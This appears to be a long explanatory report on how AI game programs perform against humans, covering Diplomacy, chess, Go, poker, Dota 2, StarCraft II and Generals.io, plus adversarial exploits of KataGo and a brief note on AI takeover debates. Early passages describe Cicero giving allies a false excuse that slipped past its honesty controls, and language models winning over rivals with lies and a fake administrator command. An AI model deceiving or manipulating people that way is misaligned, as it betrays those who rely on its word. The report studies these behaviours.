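The evidence supports the developers' account of Cicero if honesty means keeping promises about moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues used software to compare what players said with what they did. It flagged a broken commitment in 0.8 per cent of Cicero's messages to humans and 1.5 per cent of the humans' messages to each other. These rates are rough, since only about half of the flagged cases were really broken commitments. The humans nevertheless suspected Cicero of lying in 14.4 per cent of its messages, about twice as often as they suspected each other.

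Cicero could make a promise that matched its plans and later break it. If it promised to support Italy and a later message from Russia changed its plan, it would follow the new plan. Nothing in the system required it to warn Italy.

Zijlstra describes two more ways Cicero misled people. When it planned to attack a player, it often stopped writing, because the filters blocked every honest message as harmful to its position. After a move that an ally would dislike, it quite often opened the next round by apologising for not seeing the ally's message in time and saying it would otherwise have changed its orders. Allies often accepted this and kept working with Cicero, which was by then in a much better position.

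The excuse was false, since Cicero had received the message. The controls did not catch it because they compared messages with planned moves, and an excuse about the past does not contradict any planned move. Zijlstra guesses that Cicero learned the excuse from human players, who often say the same thing after a silence. The developers' claim is therefore reasonable for statements about what Cicero was going to do, but too generous as a description of how it treated its allies.

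### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Cicero was built specifically for Diplomacy, but since 2025 researchers have also had general-purpose language models play the game without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 did best.

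The standard of play was low. The game software rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid, and the small models often left their units in place. In a separate test, just telling Devstral-Small to play aggressively raised its record as France from 3 wins in 10 games to 9 in 10. Much stronger models have come out since, so these results are weak evidence of what the best current ones could do.

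Duffy and colleagues also found that the other players' attitude towards a power usually worsened as its army grew, which is how a coalition against a leader would begin. OpenAI's o3 was unusual in staying on good terms with the others while building a large army. This may have held it back, as the researchers suggest that good relations made o3 less likely to take territory from its allies. o3 clearly outscored Kimi-K2 when talking was banned, but not when the models could negotiate.

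In another experiment, all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to win them over. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey worked about as often as the best of these, and improved relations by more than twice as much. All six opponents were copies of Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model. Human experts would be unlikely to fall for the fake command, and the experiment measured declared attitudes, not whether any power called off an attack.

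Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, fine-tuned a language model to choose orders for one unit at a time, and report that it outperformed Cicero with 1.5 per cent of the training data Cicero used. The comparison appears to have involved no human players.

In 2026, researchers have mostly used Diplomacy and similar games to study how models behave with each other. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 playing a variant set in ancient China. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) introduces a simpler game of conquest, on the grounds that planning ability matters more than coordination in Diplomacy. There seems to be no published match between a current general-purpose model and strong human Diplomacy players, so Cicero and Diplodocus, both from 2022, are still the main evidence of how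 well AI plays against people.

### Six experts who know which player is the AI

Neither program faced opponents who could identify it and unite against it from the start. Participants in the Diplodocus tournament knew that each game included an AI, but not which power it controlled. Bakhtin and colleagues kept everyone anonymous partly because players might otherwise have tried to eliminate the program together. Six people could easily have agreed to attack the AI without talking. The researchers also paid participants by the hour rather than by results, to discourage cheating by collusion.

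Cicero's opponents in the online league did not know that they were playing an AI. The website told its users in general terms that it had taken part in AI research, but they did not learn about Cicero until the research was over. One player said in a chat after a game that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but this did not lead players to identify Cicero as an AI.

The 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran came closer to testing whether people would unite against a program. The human players knew that there were bots and got better at identifying them as each game went on. They marked about 5 per cent of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 2 per cent of their messages to each other. But each game had at most four humans and at least three copies of Cicero, so six people never had the chance to unite against one program.

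If six experts united from the first turn, the program would almost certainly lose, because it would have three or four units against 18 or 19 and no tactical skill could make up for that. It would need to stop them from uniting, perhaps by offering one neighbour a better deal, like the third player at heads or tails. The six would have reasons to turn on each other, since only one of them can win and the program's nearest neighbours would take most of its territory. Success would therefore depend heavily on persuasion, where Cicero did worse than the humans.

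Such a test would also need a comparison with a human champion, because experts might gang up on a famous player just as readily. The same six experts could play some games against an identified program and others against an identified champion. If the program did much worse than the champion, that would suggest people are quicker to unite against a machine, or that the machine is worse at talking them out of it.

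## Long runs against many separate opponents

Several programs have played many opponents in separate two-sided games. These opponents cannot attack the program together, as six Diplomacy players could, but they can tell each other what they have learned about it. In a title match, one champion prepares for the program and plays it repeatedly. A long run against many opponents covers more styles of play and usually more games, but the opponents may be weaker, hurried or unaware that they are playing a machine.

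### Chess teams in Bilbao

In the first Bilbao match in 2004, the chess programs beat the grandmasters 8.5–3.5. ChessBase reports that Hydra and Fritz each scored 3.5 points from four games, while Junior scored 1.5 and had the programs' only loss, to the 14-year-old Sergey Karjakin. Veselin Topalov did best for the humans, with three draws and a loss. The programs won again a year later, 8–4. Hydra and Junior scored 3 points each and Fritz 2, according to Zawya (2005).

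The 2004 score corresponds to a lead of about 150 Elo points over grandmasters whose ratings averaged 2681. With only twelve games, the true lead could have been anywhere from about 20 to 360 points. The 2005 score corresponds to a lead of 120 points.

David Levy, a computer chess expert who analysed the 2004 match for ChessBase, thought the score overstated the programs' superiority because the grandmasters had not prepared enough. All three humans reached promising positions in the last round but scored only half a point between them. Levy explained that a grandmaster may play superbly on 95 per cent of his moves and choose the second or third best on the rest, while a program rarely makes a mistake in return. After the next match, he saw little point in anyone outside the world's top ten playing a leading program (Levy 2005, *8:4 final score for the machines*).

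Between the two matches, Hydra played a conventional one-on-one match against Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world. It won by 5.5 points to 0.5, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines*. Adams could use each game to prepare for the next. In Bilbao, each program played only four games, spread over several opponents, so no opponent had much time to learn its habits. But one player's bad form could not decide a team match.

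### Sixty fast games of Go

Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, an updated version of AlphaGo played about ten games a day on two public Go servers, mostly under the name "Master". It won 60 games and lost none. One more game ended without a winner because Chen Yaoye's connection failed. CGTN's *Who's next?* counts it as a draw and gives a total of 61 games.

Master's 60 wins came against 44 professionals. Ke Jie lost three times and South Korea's Park Junghwan five times. All five players who later faced AlphaGo as a consulting team in Wuzhen also lost to Master individually. In two games the operator accidentally entered a move AlphaGo had not chosen, and AlphaGo still won.

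If Master won each game independently with probability p, its chance of winning 60 in a row was p^60, which equals 5 per cent when p is about 0.951. The run is therefore good evidence, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that Master's true win rate was at least about 95 per cent. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of at least 516 points over its opponents. If the interrupted game counts as a loss, the lower limits fall to about 92.5 per cent and 435 points.

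These limits apply to the average opponent Master played. Its first 14 games were against professionals ranked between 1 and 6 dan, on a scale that goes up to 9. Its three wins against Ke Jie would not, on their own, rule out a win rate against him as low as 37 per cent. The same is true of the formal match in May 2017, which AlphaGo also won 3–0. Combining the two sets of games raises the lower limit to only 61 per cent.

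The formal match was still a valuable test because Ke Jie had time to think. In almost all of Master's online games, players had 20 or 30 seconds per move and could overrun only twice. The American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister* (2017) quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, describing them as "unofficial online games at fast time controls". In Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players*, Rémi Coulom, who develops Go programs, said that a fast pace favours the computer, but he expected results in fast games to correlate strongly with results in slow ones.

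The games were also not fully independent, since later opponents could study the earlier games. Gu Li, one of the professionals who had lost to Master, offered 100,000 yuan to the first human to beat it, and nobody claimed the money. Players therefore had a good reason to look for any easily found weakness in Master, but they had only a week to search, and an unfamiliar plan is hard to carry out with 20 seconds per move.

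### Libratus and four professionals who shared notes

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 20 days against four specialists in the game: Dong Kim, Jimmy Chou, Daniel McAulay and Jason Les. They played separate matches in parallel, so this was the closest of these tests to a simultaneous exhibition against top players. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* explains that Libratus could play all four "at once" because it ran on about 600 nodes of a supercomputer.

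Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, or about $14.70 per hand (147 mbb/game), and beat each of its four opponents individually. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built it, report a p-value of 0.0002 if the hands are treated as independent. Libratus was therefore clearly ahead before any adjustment for luck, unlike Pluribus two years later.

The professionals pooled their findings even though they had little financial reason to help each other. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and they split a further $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst of the four. Brown told Carnegie Mellon that they studied and planned together throughout the event.

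They also had far more information than poker players usually get. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Brown said the researchers gave the players a daily log of every hand Libratus had held. In ordinary play, an opponent who folds doesn't have to show their cards, so a player sees perhaps a third of an opponent's hands. With the log, the professionals could check which cards Libratus had bluffed with.

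By sharing what they learned, the four players could search for a weakness together while playing separate matches. Suppose Libratus responded badly to one of 40 unusual bet sizes, and each player could test two sizes a day. A player working alone would need about ten days on average to find that size. Four players who divided the list would need about three days, and all four could then use it. Over a 20-day match, they would have 68 player-days to exploit the weakness, compared with 38 if each had searched alone.

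Such a search would be useless against an exact equilibrium strategy, but Libratus only approximated one. In the first two betting rounds, it usually relied on a strategy computed in advance for selected bet sizes. If an opponent bet some other amount, Libratus responded as if the bet were a nearby selected size. It could therefore respond poorly to a bet far from any of those sizes.

Each night, Libratus looked for gaps in this strategy. It ranked the first-round bet sizes the four opponents had used, taking into account how often they had used each one and how far it was from the nearest prepared size. The supercomputer then calculated responses to the sizes at the top of the list. If a calculation had made enough progress by morning, Libratus added the result to its strategy. Sandholm told Carnegie Mellon that Libratus patched the top three gaps each night.

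This made sharing less useful to the humans. If all four began using the same effective bet size, it appeared more often in the combined record, and the program was more likely to repair the weakness that night. In the example above, they might have had one day to profit from the weakness instead of 17.

Libratus ranked bets only by their frequency and size, so it did not have to identify which ones had cost it money. It also did not try to exploit the professionals' mistakes, since doing so could have created new weaknesses. The new responses came from the same kind of equilibrium calculation as the rest of its strategy, so they should have worked against any opponent. However, the repairs could only fill in missing bet sizes, so they would not have removed a flaw that came from, say, misjudging a whole type of hand.

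Later in each hand, Libratus calculated a new strategy for the current situation and randomly varied its bet sizes by up to 8 per cent, so the professionals could not rely on seeing the same bets again. They responded by playing more aggressively early in the hand, probably to avoid the later rounds where Libratus was strongest.

Brown and Sandholm did not play a second match without the overnight repairs, so we can't tell how much the repairs mattered. Because of the repairs, the humans also faced a slightly different program each day. The result is evidence about Libratus together with its supercomputer and overnight repairs.

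A larger margin against more opponents is not necessarily more impressive. The program described in *DeepStack* (2017) beat professionals by 486 mbb/game over 44,852 hands of the same two-player game, more than three times Libratus's margin. But Brown and Sandholm point out that DeepStack's opponents did not specialize in two-player poker.

### OpenAI Five against champions and the public

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls one character, called a hero. OpenAI Five controlled a whole team. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* notes that both games lasted less than 40 minutes. OG's players could coordinate with each other, so this was a win over a real team. But two wins rule out only a win rate below about 22 per cent, at the confidence level used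 for Master.

Later that month, OpenAI let anyone play against Five for just over three days, in an event called the Arena. OpenAI knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-against-one program, and it wanted to find out whether they could also beat Five. Five won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). That is a win rate of 99.4 per cent.

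Jeffrey reports in *OpenAI's Dota 2 agents display their dominance over mere mortals* that the humans abandoned 3,140 of the games Five won. Most of these players were probably losing, but some may have left for other reasons. Excluding these games lowers the win rate only to 99.0 per cent, but it raises the share of games lost from one in 173 to one in 98.

The Arena win rate is precise, but most of the opponents were ordinary players, and a professional human team might also have beaten almost all of them. The match with OG had strong enough opponents but too few games for a precise win rate. Master's run is unusual because it included many games against many top players, though the games were very fast.

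One team was responsible for ten of the 42 losses, nearly a quarter. If every team had had the same 0.6 per cent chance of winning each game, a team playing 20 games would have had less than one chance in 10^16 of winning ten. GamesBeat reports that only 115 people were on a winning side. Their average matchmaking rating was 6,500, and 63 per cent held Immortal, the game's highest rank. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, was the first to win, in 45 minutes.

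The losses were therefore concentrated among strong opponents, and a few teams could win repeatedly. The team with ten wins may have found an exploit, or it may have been very good. Other teams could have copied an exploit much more easily than exceptional skill, so if the team had found one, the 99.4 per cent win rate would have fallen quickly had the Arena stayed open. The results alone don't show which explanation is right, and reports from the time focused on who had won rather than how.

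### AlphaStar and the effect of anonymity

In 2019 DeepMind also tested its program AlphaStar in StarCraft II, a war game in which players build and command armies in real time. AlphaStar played on the public ladder, a ranking system that matches players of similar strength. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that it reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with each of the game's three factions and ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated players. About one rated player in 500 was therefore at its level or higher, so the result does not show that AlphaStar was the best player.

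AlphaStar played anonymously, so opponents did not know when they were facing it and could not easily prepare for it or warn each other about a weakness. A player who beat it with an unusual attack might never have known to try the same attack again. Anonymity matters more for a program than for a human, because a program that does not learn between games will make the same mistake each time.

Anonymity can work against the program, because a player who knows that the opponent is a famous AI may be intimidated and play worse. But games against an anonymous program are a poor measure of how experts would do if they knew what they were facing and compared notes, as the four professionals did against Libratus. Master was only partly anonymous. Many people guessed that it was a program because it hardly rested between games, and Ke Jie, who had been told in advance, still lost all three of his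 games.

### First on the ladder in Generals.io

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that was clearly ahead of its human rivals over a long run of games but still lost to them regularly. Generals.io is a browser game played on a grid. Each player's army grows over time, and the goal is to capture the opponent's base, called the general. Players see only their own territory and the squares next to it, so they have to work out where the enemy general is. Each player can make at most one move every half second, which limits the advantage of fast reactions.

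The program learned by self-play for seven days on four graphics processors. It then spent two months on the public one-against-one ladder under two account names and won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5 per cent. Against humans it won 877 of 1,069. The results were:

| Human opponents | Games | Won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated below 80 | 346 | 306 | 88.4% |
| Rated 80–89 | 235 | 198 | 84.3% |
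| Rated 90–99 | 330 | 263 | 79.7% |
| Rated 100 or above | 158 | 110 | 69.6% |
| Mithraaaa | 256 | 189 | 73.8% |
| shimatetsu | 50 | 32 | 64.0% |

Mithraaaa and shimatetsu are the two highest-rated humans. Their rows include 15 games played after the two months and overlap with the rows above.

Straka and colleagues call the program superhuman on the basis of four records:

- It was first in all ten official weekly rankings during the test.
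- It was first when they recalculated every player's rating from all 173,776 ranked games played on the ladder in those two months.
- It won significantly more than half its games against humans in every rating band.
- It was significantly ahead of each of the two strongest humans.

These criteria are sensible, but they overlap. The researchers say that the ten weekly rankings are one continuous record, not ten independent tests. In the recalculated ratings, the program was about 140 to 160 Elo points ahead of the next player. The chance that some other player was at least as good ranged from 0.3 to 25 per cent, depending on how strongly the Elo calculation favoured recent games. Among players with at least 100 games, whose ratings are more reliable, the range was 0.2 to 11 per cent.

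The results against Mithraaaa are the strongest evidence. The community regards Mithraaaa as the best player of all time, and he or she had 256 games to look for weaknesses in a program that never changed. The result against shimatetsu is less certain, because the lower limit on the win rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is 51 per cent.

The game also has a free-for-all mode, in which several players compete on one map and could turn on the strongest. Straka and colleagues trained and tested their program only in one-against-one games, so its record gives no evidence about that mode.

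### Being first and winning every game

A player can be the best in the world and still lose often. With a 12-point rating lead in chess, Carlsen would be expected to score only about 52 per cent against either of his nearest rivals. The Generals.io program has a much larger lead, but its results so far suggest that if it played ten humans rated 100 or above, it would have less than a 3 per cent chance of beating them all.

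If its true win rate against shimatetsu is 64 per cent, it would also lose a best-of-five title match about one time in four. Someone who saw only one such loss might conclude that humans were still ahead. The long run gives a more reliable ranking because luck averages out over many games.

A very high win rate does not establish that a program ranks first. OpenAI Five won a larger share of its Arena games than the Generals.io program won against even the lowest-rated group of humans, but this is weak evidence of which was further ahead of the best humans, because the two programs played different games against different opponents. Luck and hidden information also leave more room for upsets in some games than in others. In Generals.io, for example, a weaker player may guess where the stronger player's general is and capture it before the stronger player's larger army matters.

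Ladders make win rates even harder to interpret. They are designed to match players of similar strength, so a player who improves will face better opponents and may not win more often. Rank is a better measure than win rate, provided the strongest players are active on the ladder.

Neither measure describes the program's worst matchup. One Arena team's ten wins hardly affected OpenAI Five's overall record, but that team's methods most needed explaining. A program that ranks first on average can still lose most of its games to a particular opponent or style of play.

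## Handicap games and opponents who search for weaknesses

In nearly all the matches described so far, the program began with the same resources as each opponent. Opponents who united against it, as six Diplomacy players could, would together start with more than it had. Handicap games can show how large a disadvantage skill can overcome, because the organisers can keep removing pieces from the stronger side until the results are level. Games with equal resources can't show this, because a much stronger player wins them without having to overcome a disadvantage.

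Opponents working together can also look for an exploit and share it. In Go, researchers found one that beats programs far stronger than any human.

### Stockfish without its queen

Chess players usually count a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine. Each side starts with 39 points, not counting the king.

Komodo beat Nakamura in 2020 despite starting without two of its pawns, but starting without a knight was harder. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports on three matches in which Komodo Dragon, a version of the same engine, started without a knight against grandmasters. In total, Komodo Dragon won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10.

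An amateur who estimated his own rating at about 1100 did surprisingly well against Stockfish 14 when it played with pieces missing. He won nine games out of ten when it had no queen and about half when it had no bishops, but he needed about 50 games to get his first win when it was missing only a rook. The Elo formula would give him roughly a one in a million chance of winning an even game.

He exchanged pieces whenever he could. Without its queen, Stockfish had 30 points to his 39, so he had 30 per cent more material. If both sides lost all their bishops and knights, he would have 27 points to 18, or 50 per cent more, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces left to set traps. He concluded that some deficits are too large for any amount of skill to overcome. However, Stockfish's developers had not prepared it for such games, and it did little to avoid the exchanges.

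### Why ordinary engines play badly from behind

A standard engine looks for the move that does best against perfect replies. This works well in an even game, for the same reason that equilibrium play is safe against one opponent. But equilibrium play guarantees only the result of perfect play by both sides, which is a loss for a player who starts without a queen. That player can win only if the opponent makes mistakes, so it should choose moves that make mistakes likely.

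Suppose an engine playing without its queen can either exchange rooks or set a trap. Exchanging rooks scores 5 per cent on average, whatever the opponent does. The trap scores 1 per cent against the right reply and 60 per cent against any other. An engine that assumes perfect replies will exchange rooks. But if human opponents miss the right reply a fifth of the time, the trap scores 12.8 per cent on average, more than twice as much as the exchange.

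Searching for longer can make this problem worse. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by self-play like AlphaZero. Leela examines possible continuations one position at a time, and gradually spends more of its search on the replies that look best for the opponent. A short search still gives some weight to plausible mistakes, but a long one gives them almost none. Joshi compared this with a modified search, called search-contempt, in games where Leela played a fixed opponent without its queen:

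| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Search-contempt searches Leela's own moves in the usual way. It also searches the opponent's replies normally at first, but after N visits to a position where the opponent is to move, it fixes how often it tries each reply. If it has tried a reply n times by then, it keeps choosing that reply with probability n/N. For example, if N is 10 and it has tried the best reply six times, another reply three times and a blunder once, it will keep choosing the blunder 10 per cent of the time, however bad the blunder turns out to be. The rest of the search then improves only Leela's play.

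If the percentages in the table are treated as scores, the best version with search-contempt is about 370 Elo points stronger than the best version without it. Joshi reports a gain of only about 150 points against people online, which is probably a better guide to how much search-contempt helps against humans.

Leela also needed different training. Its neural network had learned from ordinary games, and Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that Leela's play got worse quickly as more pieces were removed. When the bishops were missing, it seemed to evaluate positions as if they were still there. The developers therefore fine-tuned a network on games in which Leela started without a knight against an engine that imitated strong human players.

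The handicap versions avoid exchanges much more than Stockfish did against the amateur. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers, explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. He disagreed with a forum member who thought Leela's approach would work only against humans. In the team's tests, the approach also did far better than normal engines against programs trained on human games, and he expects it to have a smaller advantage against traditional engines.

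### Results against titled players

These versions of Leela have beaten grandmasters from positions in which earlier engines lost. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that Nakamura lost 14–2, including ten games in a row, when Leela started without a knight. Other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4 per cent in 80 games against the same version, with no wins. Nakamura lost 9.5–4.5 when Leela started without a rook, and drew a very fast match when it started without its queen.

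Nakamura's knight and rook handicap games were blitz, with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. More time helps humans find the traps. Kaufman suggested that ten minutes plus five seconds per move would make the knight handicap about fair for Nakamura.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes the best evidence from slow games, an event held in Jerusalem in November 2025. Nineteen players, including two International Masters, each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Leela played at blitz speed, with up to 12 games running at once on a single graphics processor. This was a real simultaneous exhibition, though no top grandmasters played.

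Leela started 31 of the games without a rook, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5. Its opponents in these games had an average rating of 2166, so its score corresponds to a rating of 2321, or between about 2220 and 2460 allowing for chance. The true figure may be higher because many of the opponents were young and probably improving faster than their ratings. Both wins and draws earned prize money, so the players had more reason to try hard than in casual online games.

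| Leela's handicap | Opponents | Time per player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15 min + 10 s per move | 15 out of 18 (83%) |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 14 out of 16 (88%) |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5 out of 14 (68%) |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 44.5 out of 59 (75%) |
| Rook | Players in Jerusalem | 90 min + 30 s | 22 out of 31 (71%) |
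| Queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 min + 1 s | 14 out of 34 (41%) |

In the last row, Leela gave up its queen and the opponent gave up a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes this contest, which offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. At first, players had three minutes each with no extra time per move, and Leela scored over 86 per cent in 300 games against its strongest opponents. Kaufman then added one second per move. Leela's performance fell by more than 100 rating points, though some players had gained experience by then. Of the International Masters and grandmasters who tried the slower games, only Xiong finished ahead, and he had a losing record on his first day.

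The results without a rook show an even larger effect of time. Leela performed at about 2909 in blitz against the top-50 grandmasters but at 2321 in Jerusalem, a difference of nearly 600 points. The two groups differed greatly in strength, so time may not explain the whole difference. Leela also tended to allow early draws by repetition, which weaker players accepted more often, and this lowered its score in Jerusalem.

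From these results, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a player rated about 2400 would have an even match in slow chess against Leela without a rook, and one rated about 2600 against Leela without a knight. Carlsen, rated 2804, could then expect to score about 91 per cent against Leela without a rook and 76 per cent against Leela without a knight. The knight estimate is uncertain, since Leela played only two such games in Jerusalem and won both. Still, the best humans can probably beat today's Leela when it starts without a knight, if they have enough time.

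### Is there a limit to what skill can overcome?

Some people see these games as evidence that skill can overcome very large deficits, and the results since 2024 support that view more than the amateur's experiment did. He won nine games out of ten when Stockfish had no queen, but a person now needs to be close to International Master strength to break even in blitz against Leela with the same handicap. His result therefore reflected Stockfish's lack of preparation more than the limits of skill.

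Others reply that there must still be a limit. A careful beginner can always draw at noughts and crosses, even against a perfect player. In chess, no engine with only a king and three pawns could beat a competent player with a full set of pieces. Leela's success in blitz games that it started a rook down also does not show that it could do the same against opponents with hours to think.

Leela's developers estimate that each extra point of material it gives up lowers its playing strength by about 70 rating points, at least over the range of handicaps they offer. Giving up a queen instead of a knight means giving up six more points of material, which lowers its strength by about 420 rating points. Over this range, a stronger program can make up for a larger handicap, but material still matters.

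A common objection to both arguments is that chess, unlike the world, has a fixed set of possible moves. In chess, the side with fewer pieces can't recruit some of the opponent's, hide until it has gathered more, make ten moves while the opponent makes one, or invent a new kind of piece. In a real conflict, a skilful side with few resources might do things like these, so chess could understate how much skill can achieve.

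However, the other side also has more options. A government could respond to perfectly forged banknotes by issuing a new currency, whereas a chess player who falls behind can't change the rules. Real events can also be so unpredictable that greater skill makes little difference in a single contest, and the imbalance in resources might be much larger than a queen. People on both sides of debates about AI takeover cite handicap games, but we can't infer from a chess handicap how large a deficit would be decisive in a takeover attempt.

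### Blocked positions

A player without much attacking skill can sometimes draw with an engine by closing the position. Pablo Restrepo, an amateur on the same forum as Kaufman, played 14 blitz games against Leela, which started each game without a rook. He lost nine and drew five. In several of the draws, he set up his pawns so that neither side could easily break through, then moved his king back and forth. He spent most of one 125-move game doing this.

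Stockfish has similar difficulty with the blocked position described earlier. It relies on searching ahead, and for a long time it finds no line that goes wrong for White. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* adds that Leela does no better in these positions.

The problem also occurs outside artificial positions. The essay describes a chess puzzle that its author and a friend correctly judged to be a draw after reading about ten moves ahead. The engine gave a line it evaluated as winning, and its evaluation changed to a draw only as they played through the moves. In a reply to a reader, the author also mentions composed puzzles with solutions a couple of hundred moves long. People can solve them because every move is forced, but engines fail to find the solution among the alternatives.

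Stockfish's testing helps to explain why such weaknesses survive. Developers accept a change only if it performs well enough in a long series of games between versions of the program. A misjudgement that rarely affects those games has little effect on the results, even if an opponent could deliberately exploit it. In a blocked position, though, the opponent usually gets only a draw, whereas the weakness that researchers found in Go programs lets the opponent win.

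### A weak player that beats KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games at a setting where KataGo is much stronger than any human.

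The attacker is bad at Go and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. Human players can easily learn to avoid the trap.

Wang and colleagues found this exploit by training an attacker against KataGo rather than against copies of itself. The attacker began with random play and faced a fixed version of KataGo, then progressively stronger versions. When planning its moves, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The researchers therefore needed to be able to run KataGo as often as they liked, but they did not look at the numbers inside its network. Training took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, or roughly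 six years on one graphics processor.

Their first attacker had used a simpler trick, getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. A rule against premature passing stopped this attack completely, so the researchers trained another attacker against the protected version, and the new attacker found the ring.

More thinking time made KataGo harder to beat but didn't remove the weakness. The attacker won 97 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move and 72 per cent when it examined ten million. Examining ten million positions can take KataGo over an hour per move, even on a fast home computer.

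People can use the exploit too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, learned it from the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won over 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The exploit even let him win after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone, human or machine.

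Other players have used similar attacks against several strong Go programs. The trained attacker, which loses to amateurs, did much worse against programs it had not practised on, but it still won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo.

Many people, including professionals, had used KataGo since its release in 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited this weakness before they did. A long record against human opponents, such as Master's 60 wins, is therefore weak evidence that a program has no such flaw. Most opponents try to play good Go, so they rarely steer the game into the strange positions where the program fails.

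### Attempts to close the gap

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. By May 2023, the original attacker won almost no games against the new version. After further training, the attacker used a slightly different form of the same attack and won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, including KataGo's training on ring positions. Against the strongest version from December 2023, a new attacker used rings to win 65 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Another attacker won 91 per cent at 512 positions per move with a different exploit, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. After the developer added examples of both attacks to the training, a third attacker won 56 per cent against the May 2024 version,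 even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

The researchers also trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. The defender learned to beat the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 positions per move. A newly trained attacker won 81 per cent at 512 positions but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The repeated training therefore protected against some new attacks, but not all.

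For the remaining defence, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The new program reached top human strength with enough search but lost 78 per cent of its games to an attacker trained against it, so the type of network alone doesn't explain the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that faces only copies of itself may never need to learn to judge these rings correctly.

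No published test appears to cover a KataGo version newer than May 2024, so it is unclear whether the latest versions are still vulnerable. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for similar weaknesses without training an attacker, by searching for situations where a program plays badly. If such methods work widely, exploits will become easier to find.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested a different kind of attack in small games, including versions of poker. The attacker removed some of the program's available actions at carefully chosen moments. In Leduc poker, this did 2.2 to 4.8 times as much damage as removing actions at random, and the advantage was greater in larger versions of the game. The same attack worked on other programs. But opponents can't normally remove each other's actions, so this is only indirect evidence about what they could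 achieve within the rules.

### What one exploit is worth to many opponents

A program's average strength and its worst-case strength can be very different. Suppose twenty copies of the 2022 version of KataGo played the world's twenty best professionals, none of whom knew about the ring attack. KataGo would probably win almost every game. If the copies instead played twenty far weaker amateurs who could use the attack as well as Pelrine, KataGo would lose about 18 of the 20 games.

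Ratings can't predict that a weak player will reliably beat a much stronger one, because they are based on the assumption that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones. Wang and colleagues' attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet the attacker loses to amateurs. An average over ordinary opponents also gives little weight to the few who know an exploit, just as OpenAI Five's overall win rate didn't reveal that one team had beaten it ten times.

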